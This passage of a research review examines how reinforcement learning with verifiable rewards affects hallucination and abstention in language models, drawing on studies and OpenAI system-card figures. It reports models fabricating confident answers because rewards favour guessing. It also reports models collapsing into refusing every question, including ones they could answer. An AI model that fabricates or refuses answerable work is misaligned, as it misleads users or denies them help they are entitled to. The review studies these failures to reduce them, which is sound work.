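RLVR lowered abstention by two points in the smaller model and one point in the larger. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a degradation, and the drop is consistent with the incentive account. But preference training had added ten points in both models, and the judge misclassifies about one reply in eight, so such a small change is weak evidence by itself. On questions with missing context, abstention fell most sharply earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the example conversations contained few such questions.

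The benchmark's best-known result, an average fall of 24% in abstention, comes from comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they are based on. Abstention fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for the version that DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning, and from 71% for Qwen2.5 32B to 43% for a reasoning version called s1.1. These drops of 20 and 28 percentage points average 24. Both reasoning models were slightly more accurate than their counterparts on answerable questions.

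However, the developers of both reasoning models used distillation, meaning supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions from a stronger model, rather than reinforcement learning. The 24-point fall therefore shows what can happen when a model imitates reasoning, but it is weak evidence about the effects of verifiable rewards. OpenAI did use reinforcement learning for o1, which abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. That gap is much smaller, but OpenAI has disclosed too little about the two models for this to count as a controlled comparison.

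RLVR thus had a large effect in Shi and colleagues' experiment and a very small one in Tülu. One likely reason is that Shi and colleagues trained only on mathematics problems, while Tülu's last stage also included instructions that a program could check had been followed. Tülu had also acquired much of its tendency to abstain just before RLVR, and AbstentionBench counts many more kinds of reply as abstention than Shi and colleagues' test does.

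Both studies mainly test whether a model notices that a question has no answer. Fabricating a fact is a related but different problem, because the answer can exist without the model knowing it, as with an unlisted birthday. Some evidence suggests that the effect of mathematical training extends beyond unanswerable questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes work by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics increased invented tool use.

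### Errors in longer reasoning

Kirichenko and colleagues also examined the effect of reasoning length without further training. They stopped s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. With more reasoning, it became more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained less on UMWP, and its abstention did not improve on a version of GSM8K with the background information removed. DeepSeek's distilled Llama model showed the same trend, but the results were mixed when the researchers varied o1's "reasoning effort" setting.

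The reasoning models often invented information that a question had left out. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, so a model could identify a problem with the question and then answer as if the problem did not exist. A system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can repair a basic weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. Still, the prompt's effect and the quick recovery in Shi and colleagues' experiment suggest that reasoning models keep some ability to abstain.

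Long reasoning can also cause errors on questions that do have answers. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) report much higher hallucination rates for six reasoning models than for similar non-reasoning models on TruthfulQA and two other tests. They then examined 200 questions from HaluEval, a test in which the model judges which of two answers is correct, that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had answered wrongly. Most of R1's errors came from a false step in its reasoning. Because Li and Ng picked only questions that R1 got wrong, this sample doesn't show how common its errors were.

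Li and Ng blame rewarding only the final answer, and argue mathematically that it makes training unreliable. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. When p is small, most attempts earn no reward and teach the model nothing, but a rare success causes a large update. Their formulas imply that the variance of the update divided by the square of its average is (1 − p)/p. This ratio is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right 1% of the time, so training on very hard questions is erratic. Li and Ng also show that if a model always gives the same wrong answer, it receives no signal to change, because it never produces the right one.

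These results help explain how a confident error can survive training, but they do not show that training makes such errors more common. Li and Ng argue that training raises the risk of hallucination because the model must keep trying varied answers to find correct ones. Their argument concerns what successful training would require, and they do not derive from it how much a model's error rate should rise.

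### Falsehoods that a correct answer rewards

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) explain in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* how a model could learn falsehoods that it wrote itself. In their example, a model suggests in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts the claim, and still gives the correct final answer, "Mount Everest". The checker rewards the whole reply, so training raises the probability of all its words, including those that placed Everest in Arizona.

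The researchers tested the idea on six open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo families, using GRPO on questions from TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, and QuALITY, which asks about particular stories and articles. For QuALITY, they first gave the models extra pretraining on those texts. They extracted false statements from replies with a correct final answer and turned each one into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one of four options. They then compared how often the model chose the falsehood before and after the update that rewarded the reply containing it.

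After training, the models chose rewarded falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 5.66 points on QuALITY and 4.01 on TriviaQA. Falsehoods from questions outside the training set earned no reward, and the models chose them only 0.17 points more often.

Atmakuru and Goyal also looked at falsehoods from training replies with a wrong final answer. GRPO makes such replies less likely, and on TriviaQA all six models chose these falsehoods less often after training. A general change in the models does not easily explain the results, because the effect of training on a falsehood depended on whether the reply containing it had earned the reward.

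Training reinforced false statements about as much when the model retracted them as when it did not. On TriviaQA, the average increases for retracted and unretracted falsehoods were within 0.18 points of each other in every model. Retraction is useful in mathematics because it keeps a mistake from reaching the answer, but the reward still reinforces the mistake.

The effect was generally strongest on the hardest questions, probably because of how GRPO scales its updates. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If correct replies earn one point and incorrect ones earn none, the only correct reply in a group of eight gets a weight of about 2.6. If seven of the eight are correct, each of those seven gets about 0.4. A falsehood in the only correct reply to a hard question is therefore reinforced about seven times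 as strongly as one in a correct reply to an easy question.

The models mostly retained these falsehoods through a second pass over the training questions. Adding a KL penalty of strength 0.001 reduced the average increase on QuALITY by only 0.52 points. Results were similar with PPO, an older algorithm that Shi and colleagues had used, as one would expect if the cause is the reward rather than something specific to GRPO.

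In another version of the test, "None of the above" replaced one of the options. After training had rewarded a falsehood, the models chose "None of the above" 7.23 percentage points less often on average. For unrewarded falsehoods from outside the training set, the average change was 0.07 points, although the rate rose for some models and fell for others. These models therefore became less likely to reject the specific falsehoods that training had rewarded, whereas Shi and colleagues' models appear to have become less cautious in general.

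Atmakuru and Goyal warn that choosing a falsehood from a list doesn't mean a model would produce it when writing freely. They found that the models gave rewarded falsehoods a higher probability as a continuation of the original question, which is closer to ordinary writing. But they did not measure how often the falsehoods appeared in new replies.

Another weakness of the multiple-choice questions is that they often left out the true answer. The researchers checked 200 QuALITY questions and found it in none of them, so the models were choosing only between falsehoods. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, 39 included the true answer. On those 39, the models chose the truth 27 times before training and 15 times after it, while their choices of the falsehood rose from 8 to 14. This is the study's most direct sign that falsehoods displaced facts, but it comes from only 39 questions.

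The models had also leaned towards many of these falsehoods before training, so training mostly strengthened existing beliefs. Qwen3-4B, for example, chose the rewarded TriviaQA falsehoods 35.1% of the time before the update and 38.3% after it.

A developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the problem. Over two passes through the training questions, accuracy on unseen questions rose by an average of 8.93 points on QuALITY and 3.22 points on TriviaQA. But when Atmakuru and Goyal used a language model to check samples of correct replies, it found a false statement in 27% to 55% of the reasoning sentences, depending on the model and the question set. If those counts are roughly right, ordinary training on factual questions exposes models to many false statements they could learn.

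### When reasoning makes models more accurate

Some reasoning models answer factual questions better than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek reported a higher SimpleQA score for R1, but OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated more than o1. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in how developers trained such models. Many developers first teach a model to imitate examples of long reasoning and then apply reinforcement learning. Others use only one of these methods. The table compares the accuracy of six of the models with that of a non-reasoning counterpart.

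| Training for reasoning | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
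| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All four models trained with both imitation of reasoning and reinforcement learning were more accurate than their counterparts on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The three trained with reinforcement learning alone all did worse on TriviaQA, and two of them also did worse on SimpleQA. All five models trained only to imitate reasoning had lower average accuracy across the two tests.

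Yao and colleagues found that models trained with an incomplete pipeline were more likely to repeat the same flawed reasoning in different words. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone also tended to give final answers that did not match their reasoning. Distilled models may do worse because the larger model's worked solutions rely on facts the distilled models never learned.

The comparisons in the table are less controlled than they appear. The researchers compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which is a finished assistant, not the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1. For Qwen3-32B, they compared the same model with its reasoning switched on and off. That gain measures the effect of reasoning when the model answers, so we can't tell from it whether the training improved or damaged the model's knowledge.

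Reasoning while answering can reduce a model's factual errors, as it did when Calderon and colleagues gave models time to recall stored facts. This benefit is compatible with the harm that Atmakuru and Goyal found. A model might use its reasoning to retrieve a fact, while training on that same reasoning strengthens a falsehood mentioned in it.

Yao and colleagues counted only correct answers, so an invented answer, an "I don't know" and a reply stuck in a loop were all scored the same. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's 30-point drop on TriviaQA is a serious loss, but fabrication may not account for all of it.

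This may partly explain why Li and Ng reached the opposite conclusion about DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a disagreement that the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) leaves open. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 20% wrongly, and abstains on the rest. After training, it answers 65% correctly and 30% wrongly, and abstains on 5%. Its accuracy has risen by five points and its error rate by ten. Yao and colleagues would record an improvement, but the model would appear to hallucinate more on a test such as TruthfulQA, which counts an abstention as truthful.

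That can't be the whole explanation, because on HaluEval the models had to judge between two given answers. The tests also differ in that SimpleQA and TriviaQA require a model to recall a fact, while TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats a popular misconception. Extra reasoning may help more with recall than with avoiding misconceptions, or the reverse. Four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models were also distilled, and Yao and colleagues' results suggest that such models would do badly.

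It is hard to know how far these results apply to the largest commercial models, because Shi and colleagues trained no model above 8 billion parameters, and Atmakuru and Goyal none above about 30 billion. Within that range, memorisation did not clearly decrease with model size. On TriviaQA, the increase was 3.19 points for the smallest Qwen3 model and 3.77 for the largest, though on QuALITY it fell from 5.85 to 4.44. The effect of unanswerable problems did depend on the model. A 10% share of them worked for the three larger models but almost failed for the smallest.

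Commercial developers also don't have to use the plain reward from these experiments. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that some tasks were impossible, which is close to Shi and colleagues' remedy. How often a released model abstains may therefore reflect both the harm from reinforcement learning and the attempt to correct it, and outsiders cannot separate the two effects without copies of the model from before and after each stage.

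## Experiments that reward saying "I don't know"

Shi and colleagues restored abstention by adding mathematics problems for which "I don't know" was the right answer. Another approach keeps ordinary, answerable questions and changes how training scores an abstention. If models fabricate because training rewards guesses, changing that score should change how often they fabricate. Several teams have tested this since 2025. Most of their models fabricated less, but some stopped answering altogether.

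### Eight replies under two rewards

GRPO weights each reply by its advantage, which is positive if the reply scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Suppose a model writes eight replies to a question about where a chemist was born. One is correct, three say "I don't know" and four name the wrong town.

| Replies | Accuracy-only score | Advantage | Three-way score | Advantage |
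|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.98 |
| 3 abstentions | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.54 |
| 4 wrong | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.90 |

Under accuracy-only scoring, the average score is 0.125, and training discourages abstentions and errors equally. Deducting a point for each error lowers the average to −0.375. An abstention now scores above average, so training encourages it.

The three-way reward favours abstention only when wrong replies to a question outnumber correct ones, because only then is the average score below the zero given for abstaining. With four correct replies, three abstentions and one error, each abstention would have an advantage of −0.54. This agrees with the earlier threshold formula, which sets the confidence needed to answer at 50% when the penalty for an error is one point.

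The two rewards differ most when no reply is correct. If one reply abstains and seven are wrong, the model learns nothing from accuracy-only scoring, but the three-way reward gives the abstention an advantage of +2.65.

### The same training with a different reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the three-way reward to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. For comparison, they trained each model with a reward that treated an abstention as an error. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents.

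With documents, the three-way reward lowered Llama's average error rate from 54.1% to 18.8% and raised its accuracy from 37.7% to 44.4%. The comparison model, which differed only in its reward, almost never abstained. It answered about eight more questions per hundred correctly, at 52.2%, but was wrong on 47.7%. This difference in error rates is strong evidence that scoring affects how often a model fabricates.

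When the models answered without documents, the improvement came from abstention. Llama's error rate fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its accuracy fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen's error rate fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but it abstained on more than two-thirds of the questions and its accuracy fell by four percentage points.

Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining on CRAG. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 errors and about one correct answer per hundred questions. Raising it again, to 0.5, removed fewer than four more errors and six more correct answers, so the additional abstentions mostly replaced answers the model would have got right.

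That point depends on the model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two smaller models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. If an abstention scores r, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The second column of the table shows this threshold.

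| Score for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model gains nothing by abstaining when the reward for it is −0.5, and neither model abstained. When the reward was 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. Before training, it got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer, for an average score of about −0.06, so abstaining on everything was a large improvement. Qwen got 67.5% right and averaged 0.35, slightly more than it could earn by never answering. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points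 may be chance, but Granite's shift to abstaining on every question is far too large to be chance.

### Collapse into universal abstention

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with the three-way reward on Natural Questions, a set of general factual questions. Early in training, most of the groups that could affect abstention contained only errors and abstentions, and each of these made abstention more likely. With small batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. With no attempted answers to reward, every reply got the same score and the model stopped learning, even though it could have answered some of the questions correctly.

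A tiny reward for abstaining can have the same effect. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to search Wikipedia over several steps before answering. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.05. The trained model abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right.

Refusing every question was far from the best policy. Under this rule, abstaining scores better than answering only when the chance of being right is below 5%, and the same model got 49% of questions right when abstentions scored nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that refusing is much easier than searching successfully, so an untrained agent learns it first. In a second version, the model began by imitating 5,000 searches by a stronger model. It then refused only 24% of questions, even when abstaining earned a reward of 0.2.

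Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model may stay collapsed. If p is the probability that the model answers a question, both the reward's influence on p and the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting model are multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. The KL penalty's pull is therefore weakest when the model has almost stopped answering.

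In their analysis, this collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average, as it did for Granite, and different questions share part of the mechanism that decides whether to answer. Errors on hard questions can then make the model abstain on easy ones too.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mix of easy questions, which it usually got right, and hard questions, which it usually got wrong. On 500 easy questions held back from training, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. The model's failures on hard questions had therefore made it stop answering easy ones that it could still answer correctly.

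Collapse isn't always permanent. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps, but then recovered on most of the easy questions. That was a single run, and few developers would wait that long to see whether a model recovered. They might also miss the problem, because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops losing points for errors.

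GRPO can also make the size of a developer's penalty for wrong answers irrelevant. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and the eighth is wrong. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the wrong reply's advantage is −2.65 whether it lost one point or nine. If the eighth reply were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. Training then favours answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, even though a nine-point penalty should require 90% confidence.

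*TruthRL* avoided collapse, and Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions may not have met the first condition. With documents, the untrained Llama model did get more CRAG questions right than wrong. Without documents, Qwen got many more wrong than right, yet it still answered about a third of the CRAG questions after training, so meeting the condition doesn't make total collapse certain. The risk may still extend to larger models. Using Artificial Analysis's results, Che and colleagues estimate that at least 33 of more than 36 leading models lose points overall on difficult factual questions when each error subtracts one point.

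### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

KARL's reward depends on the group of replies. If at least one reply is correct, abstentions and errors both score −1. If none is correct, abstentions score 1. Gao and colleagues also train on half the questions with an accuracy-only reward, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to abstain.

On Natural Questions, Llama trained with KARL had an accuracy of 42.7% and an error rate of 16.7%, against 34.9% and 11.5% with the plain three-way reward. KARL thus gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones. By these figures, it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the credit for a right one. KARL is also lenient in deciding which questions the model "knows". In the example of the chemist, one correct reply in five attempts would be enough for training to discourage "I don't know".

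Zhang and colleagues instead estimate, before training, the model's chance of answering each training question correctly. With their preferred setting, the basic reward for abstaining is 1 − p^0.2, where p is that estimate. The reward is 0.02 for a question the model gets right 90% of the time and 0.21 for one it gets right 30% of the time. It falls further if the model abstains more often than the estimates predict. Applied after the imitation stage, this method gave 52.9% accuracy and 19.2% refusals. The same training without any reward for abstaining gave 55.2% accuracy and 1.2% refusals.

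A model that never abstains poses the opposite problem, because GRPO can't reinforce a reply that doesn't occur. When Gao and colleagues used only the accuracy reward in the first stage, abstentions disappeared and did not return in the second. Jha and colleagues had the same problem on open-ended mathematics, where Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training. They first fine-tuned it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, the model abstained 39% of the time, but its accuracy was 35%, down from 46% before any training.

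### Scoring stated confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, based their reward on the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting and similar fields that squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome:

*reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²*

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the model's average reward is 0.09 when it states 30% confidence and −0.27 when it states 90%. When the stated confidence equals the chance of being right, the average reward is the square of that chance, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

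The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and sometimes removed one or both of the paragraphs. The model trained for correctness alone answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly, but its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. With the new calibration reward, accuracy was slightly lower, at 62.1%, and the gap was 3 points.

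This does not by itself reduce fabrication, because the model still answers every time and someone has to decide which answers to withhold. To fix collapse, Che and colleagues propose requiring an answer and a confidence estimate throughout training, then withholding answers below a confidence threshold once the model is in use. Since the model never abstains in training, it can't learn to abstain on everything. They also recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score, because a model scored only on its calibration could raise its score by giving answers that are almost certain to be wrong and reporting low confidence in them.

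In their tests of this repair, the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy and calibration improved. But the researchers used a small additional program to read confidence from the model's internal state. They did not test whether the repair works with confidence stated in words, which is what Damani and colleagues trained.

### Saying what is missing

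Saying "I don't know" is often less useful than explaining why a question can't be answered. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions of which about 30% were unanswerable. One unanswerable question gave enough information to find x and then asked for x² + y without defining y. On such questions, the model earned 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. It lost a point for abstaining on an answerable question.

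Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the model gave a correct explanation for 55.1% of them. Refusals of answerable questions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%, but without the penalty for unnecessary refusals they rose to 36.2%. The model already had much of this ability before training, since it refused 59.2% of unanswerable questions when its prompt included five examples, only one of them unanswerable.

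### The cost in correct answers

The table compares each model before and after training. Where a study reported only two of the three measures, the third is the remainder. The last column gives the accuracy of the same model after similar training that did not reward abstention.

| Study and test | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention | Accuracy without rewarding abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
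| *TruthRL*, Llama 8B, with documents | 37.7% → 44.4% | 54.1% → 18.8% | 8.2% → 36.8% | 52.2% |
| *TruthRL*, Llama 8B, from memory | 32.1% → 31.0% | 53.1% → 20.5% | 14.8% → 48.5% | 36.7% |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama 8B | 38.7% → 42.7% | 55.3% → 16.7% | 6.0% → 40.6% | 56.3% |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen3 4B, score of 0.3 | 65.4% → 48.0% | 27.3% → 10.3% | 7.3% → 41.0% | Not reported |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite 2B, score of 0.3 | 44.8% → 0% | 48.6% → 0% | 6.6% → 100% | Not reported |
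| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, after imitation | 53.0% → 52.9% | 47.0% → 27.9% | 0% → 19.2% | 55.2% |
| Liang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B, answerable questions | 48.8% → 57.2% | 32.4% → 22.4% | 18.8% → 20.4% | 67.5% |

Accuracy falls in four of the seven rows, though only slightly in two of them. Comparing with the starting model understates the loss in accuracy, because reinforcement learning can raise the accuracy of a model that always answers. KARL, for example, was four points more accurate than the starting model but almost 14 points less accurate than the model trained only to be right. It avoided about two errors for each correct answer it gave up.

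### Unfamiliar subjects

A model that has learned when to abstain on one set of questions may misjudge when to abstain on another. Gao and colleagues trained Llama on Natural Questions and tested it on biomedical questions. With the plain three-way reward, its error rate on the biomedical questions fell from 43.9% to 4.0%, but its accuracy also fell, from 55.8% to 39.0%. With KARL, accuracy was 57.7% and the error rate was 9.5%. Both models abstained on the biomedical questions too, but only the one trained with KARL still answered most of the questions it could.

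In one of these experiments, supervised fine-tuning generalised worse than training with the three-way reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all of 256 attempts. When given school mathematics problems, that model abstained on 91.3% of them, although the original model had solved 83%. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

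Confidence estimates also become less reliable on question sets the model wasn't trained on. On six of these, Damani and colleagues' model had an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy, seven times its gap on HotpotQA. That was still much smaller than the 46-point gap for the model trained only for correctness. But a threshold chosen on HotpotQA would let through more wrong answers elsewhere, as Moon found with obscure trivia.

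All these tests use questions with short answers, and the models have at most 8 billion parameters. The same rewards may have different effects on a large assistant that also has to write essays and software.

### Checking each step and each claim

Grading a whole reply with one of three scores is too crude for long answers, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge in KARL. Li and Ng, who blamed hallucination partly on rewarding only the final answer, proposed checking the individual steps of a model's reasoning against evidence during training. This could keep training from reinforcing false steps that happen to lead to a correct answer. But when Wei, Yang and colleagues added a reward for the quality of the reasoning, the simpler three-way reward generally worked better.

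For long answers, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a reward with three parts. A program splits each answer into claims and checks them against web searches. If F of T claims are true, the reward is:

*F/(T + 1) + a × log(1 + F) + b × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)*

The first part rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and a and b set the weights. The judge compares the answer with one from the starting model. Each part keeps the model from raising its reward by giving a worse answer. A model rewarded only for the share of its claims that were true learned to write very little. When the researchers also rewarded detail, a model asked about Leon Wildes called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

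In a long answer, a model can abstain by leaving out a doubtful claim, and this reward favors doing so only slightly. If an answer has 39 true claims and one false one, deleting the false claim raises the first part of the reward from 0.951 to 0.975. Even so, on six tests of long answers, training reduced the share of false or unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of correct facts by 23%. The judge preferred the trained model's answers at least as often as the starting model's.

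The researchers also made the checker fast enough for training by cutting the average time per answer from two minutes to less than five seconds. They used the original, slower version for the final tests. But both versions work the same way, so the model may have learned to avoid claims this kind of checker rejects, including true ones that are hard to find on the web. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a different design, which prepares a checklist of facts for each question in advance and penalises overly long answers. A checklist can show what an answer leaves out, but someone has to decide which facts belong on it.

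## What developers report about their own models

Outsiders can rarely test a commercial model before and after a stage of training, so they rely partly on the figures developers publish in system cards. In the best-known example, OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, its private set of questions about people.

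### The reversal of April 2025

The table gives OpenAI's results on PersonQA and SimpleQA. The last two columns are calculated from the other two.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Neither right nor wrong | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
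| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more false ones. It did not explain why, and wrote that "more research is needed".

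The calculated columns are correct only if both of OpenAI's rates are shares of all questions. The card doesn't make this clear, and it describes the tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If both rates were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to about 100%, but o1's PersonQA rates add up to only 63%. But accuracy could still be a share of all questions and the hallucination rate a share of attempted ones. The share of questions without a right or wrong answer would then have fallen from 44% for o1 to 12% for o3, instead of from 37% to 8%. Either way, o3 answered many questions that o1 had left open, and more than half of the extra answers were wrong.

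On the simpler assumption, replies that were neither right nor wrong fell by 29 percentage points from o1 to o3. Correct answers rose by 12 points and wrong ones by 17, so about 41% of the additional answers were right, compared with 75% of the answers o1 gave. These are net changes, and o3 may have got some questions wrong that o1 got right. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns nothing, o3 outscores o1 on PersonQA only when the penalty for an error is less than about 0.7 points.

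OpenAI called the effect minor on SimpleQA, where o3's hallucination rate was seven points higher than o1's. But o1 had left only 9% of those questions unanswered, so the rate had little room to rise. By these figures, o3 answered almost all of them.

The figures only partly support OpenAI's explanation for o4-mini's higher error rate. The model left twice as many PersonQA questions unanswered as o3 did, so its error rate does reflect a lack of knowledge. But a model that lacks knowledge can also decline to answer, and o4-mini did so less often than o1. Of the questions each model didn't get right, o4-mini gave a wrong answer to 75% and o1 to 30%.

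### Whether reinforcement learning was the cause

One would expect a reward that gives no credit for "I don't know" to produce this pattern of fewer abstentions, slightly more correct answers and many more wrong ones. Shi and colleagues deliberately produced a similar loss of abstention. But OpenAI trained o1, o3 and o4-mini with large-scale reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not include a model trained without it. The models may also differ in their pretraining, example conversations and reward details.

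The test conditions may have affected the results too. OpenAI built o3 to use tools, including web search. OpenAI says on its public page of evaluation results that it ran its hallucination tests without browsing, and that browsing would probably improve some scores. A model trained to look things up may do worse when it has to answer from memory. Since PersonQA is about people, some of o1's non-answers may have been refusals on privacy grounds rather than admissions of ignorance.

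The PersonQA rate for o4-mini also fell by an unexplained 12 points between April and August 2025. The 17-point gap between o1 and o3 is larger, but not by enough to rule out a change in the test or in the model version.

OpenAI could distinguish between some of these explanations by making o1 answer the questions it had left unanswered. If o1 got about two-fifths of them right, the main difference would be that o3 attempts more questions, rather than that it has learned more facts. This result still wouldn't show whether reinforcement learning caused o3 to attempt more.

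### GPT-5 and its successors

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI also counted errors in replies to prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's, a fall of 26%. GPT-5 also gave 44% fewer replies with at least one major factual error.

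If errors of all kinds had become 26% rarer and were scattered at random, the share of replies containing one would have fallen by at most 26%. The actual fall of 44% suggests that major errors declined more than minor ones, that replies contained fewer claims, or that the remaining errors clustered in fewer replies.

Later versions did not improve steadily. The news site Aigazine reports these figures from the system card for GPT-5.2.

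| Model | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 made more errors than GPT-5 on both measures, so GPT-5.2's improvement looks larger when compared with GPT-5.1. Aigazine describes the improvement in GPT-5.2 as roughly 30 to 40%, which is about right for the fall in replies with a major error relative to GPT-5.1. Relative to GPT-5, the fall is only 21%.

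The 1.1% comes from a later card than the 9.6% and is for the Thinking version of GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, so the two figures don't establish a ninefold improvement in GPT-5. The difference could come from the reasoning, the prompts or the grading.

The grader for the GPT-5.2 comparison was another AI model with web access. Web access helps it catch false claims, but when error rates are this low, the grader's own mistakes can greatly affect the results. Suppose 1% of a model's claims are false, and the grader catches half of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the true ones. The measured error rate will be about 1%, which is correct, but half of the flagged claims will be true. The rates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 differ by only 0.3 percentage points, so if the grader is slightly more likely to flag claims written in one model's style, that could account for much of the gap. The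 reply-level figures are larger, but they depend on the same grader.

### Conversations that users flagged

By September 2026, OpenAI had changed its approach again. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it collected ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It gave these to Astra and measured how often a reply contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the reported error. The card shows the rates only in a chart.

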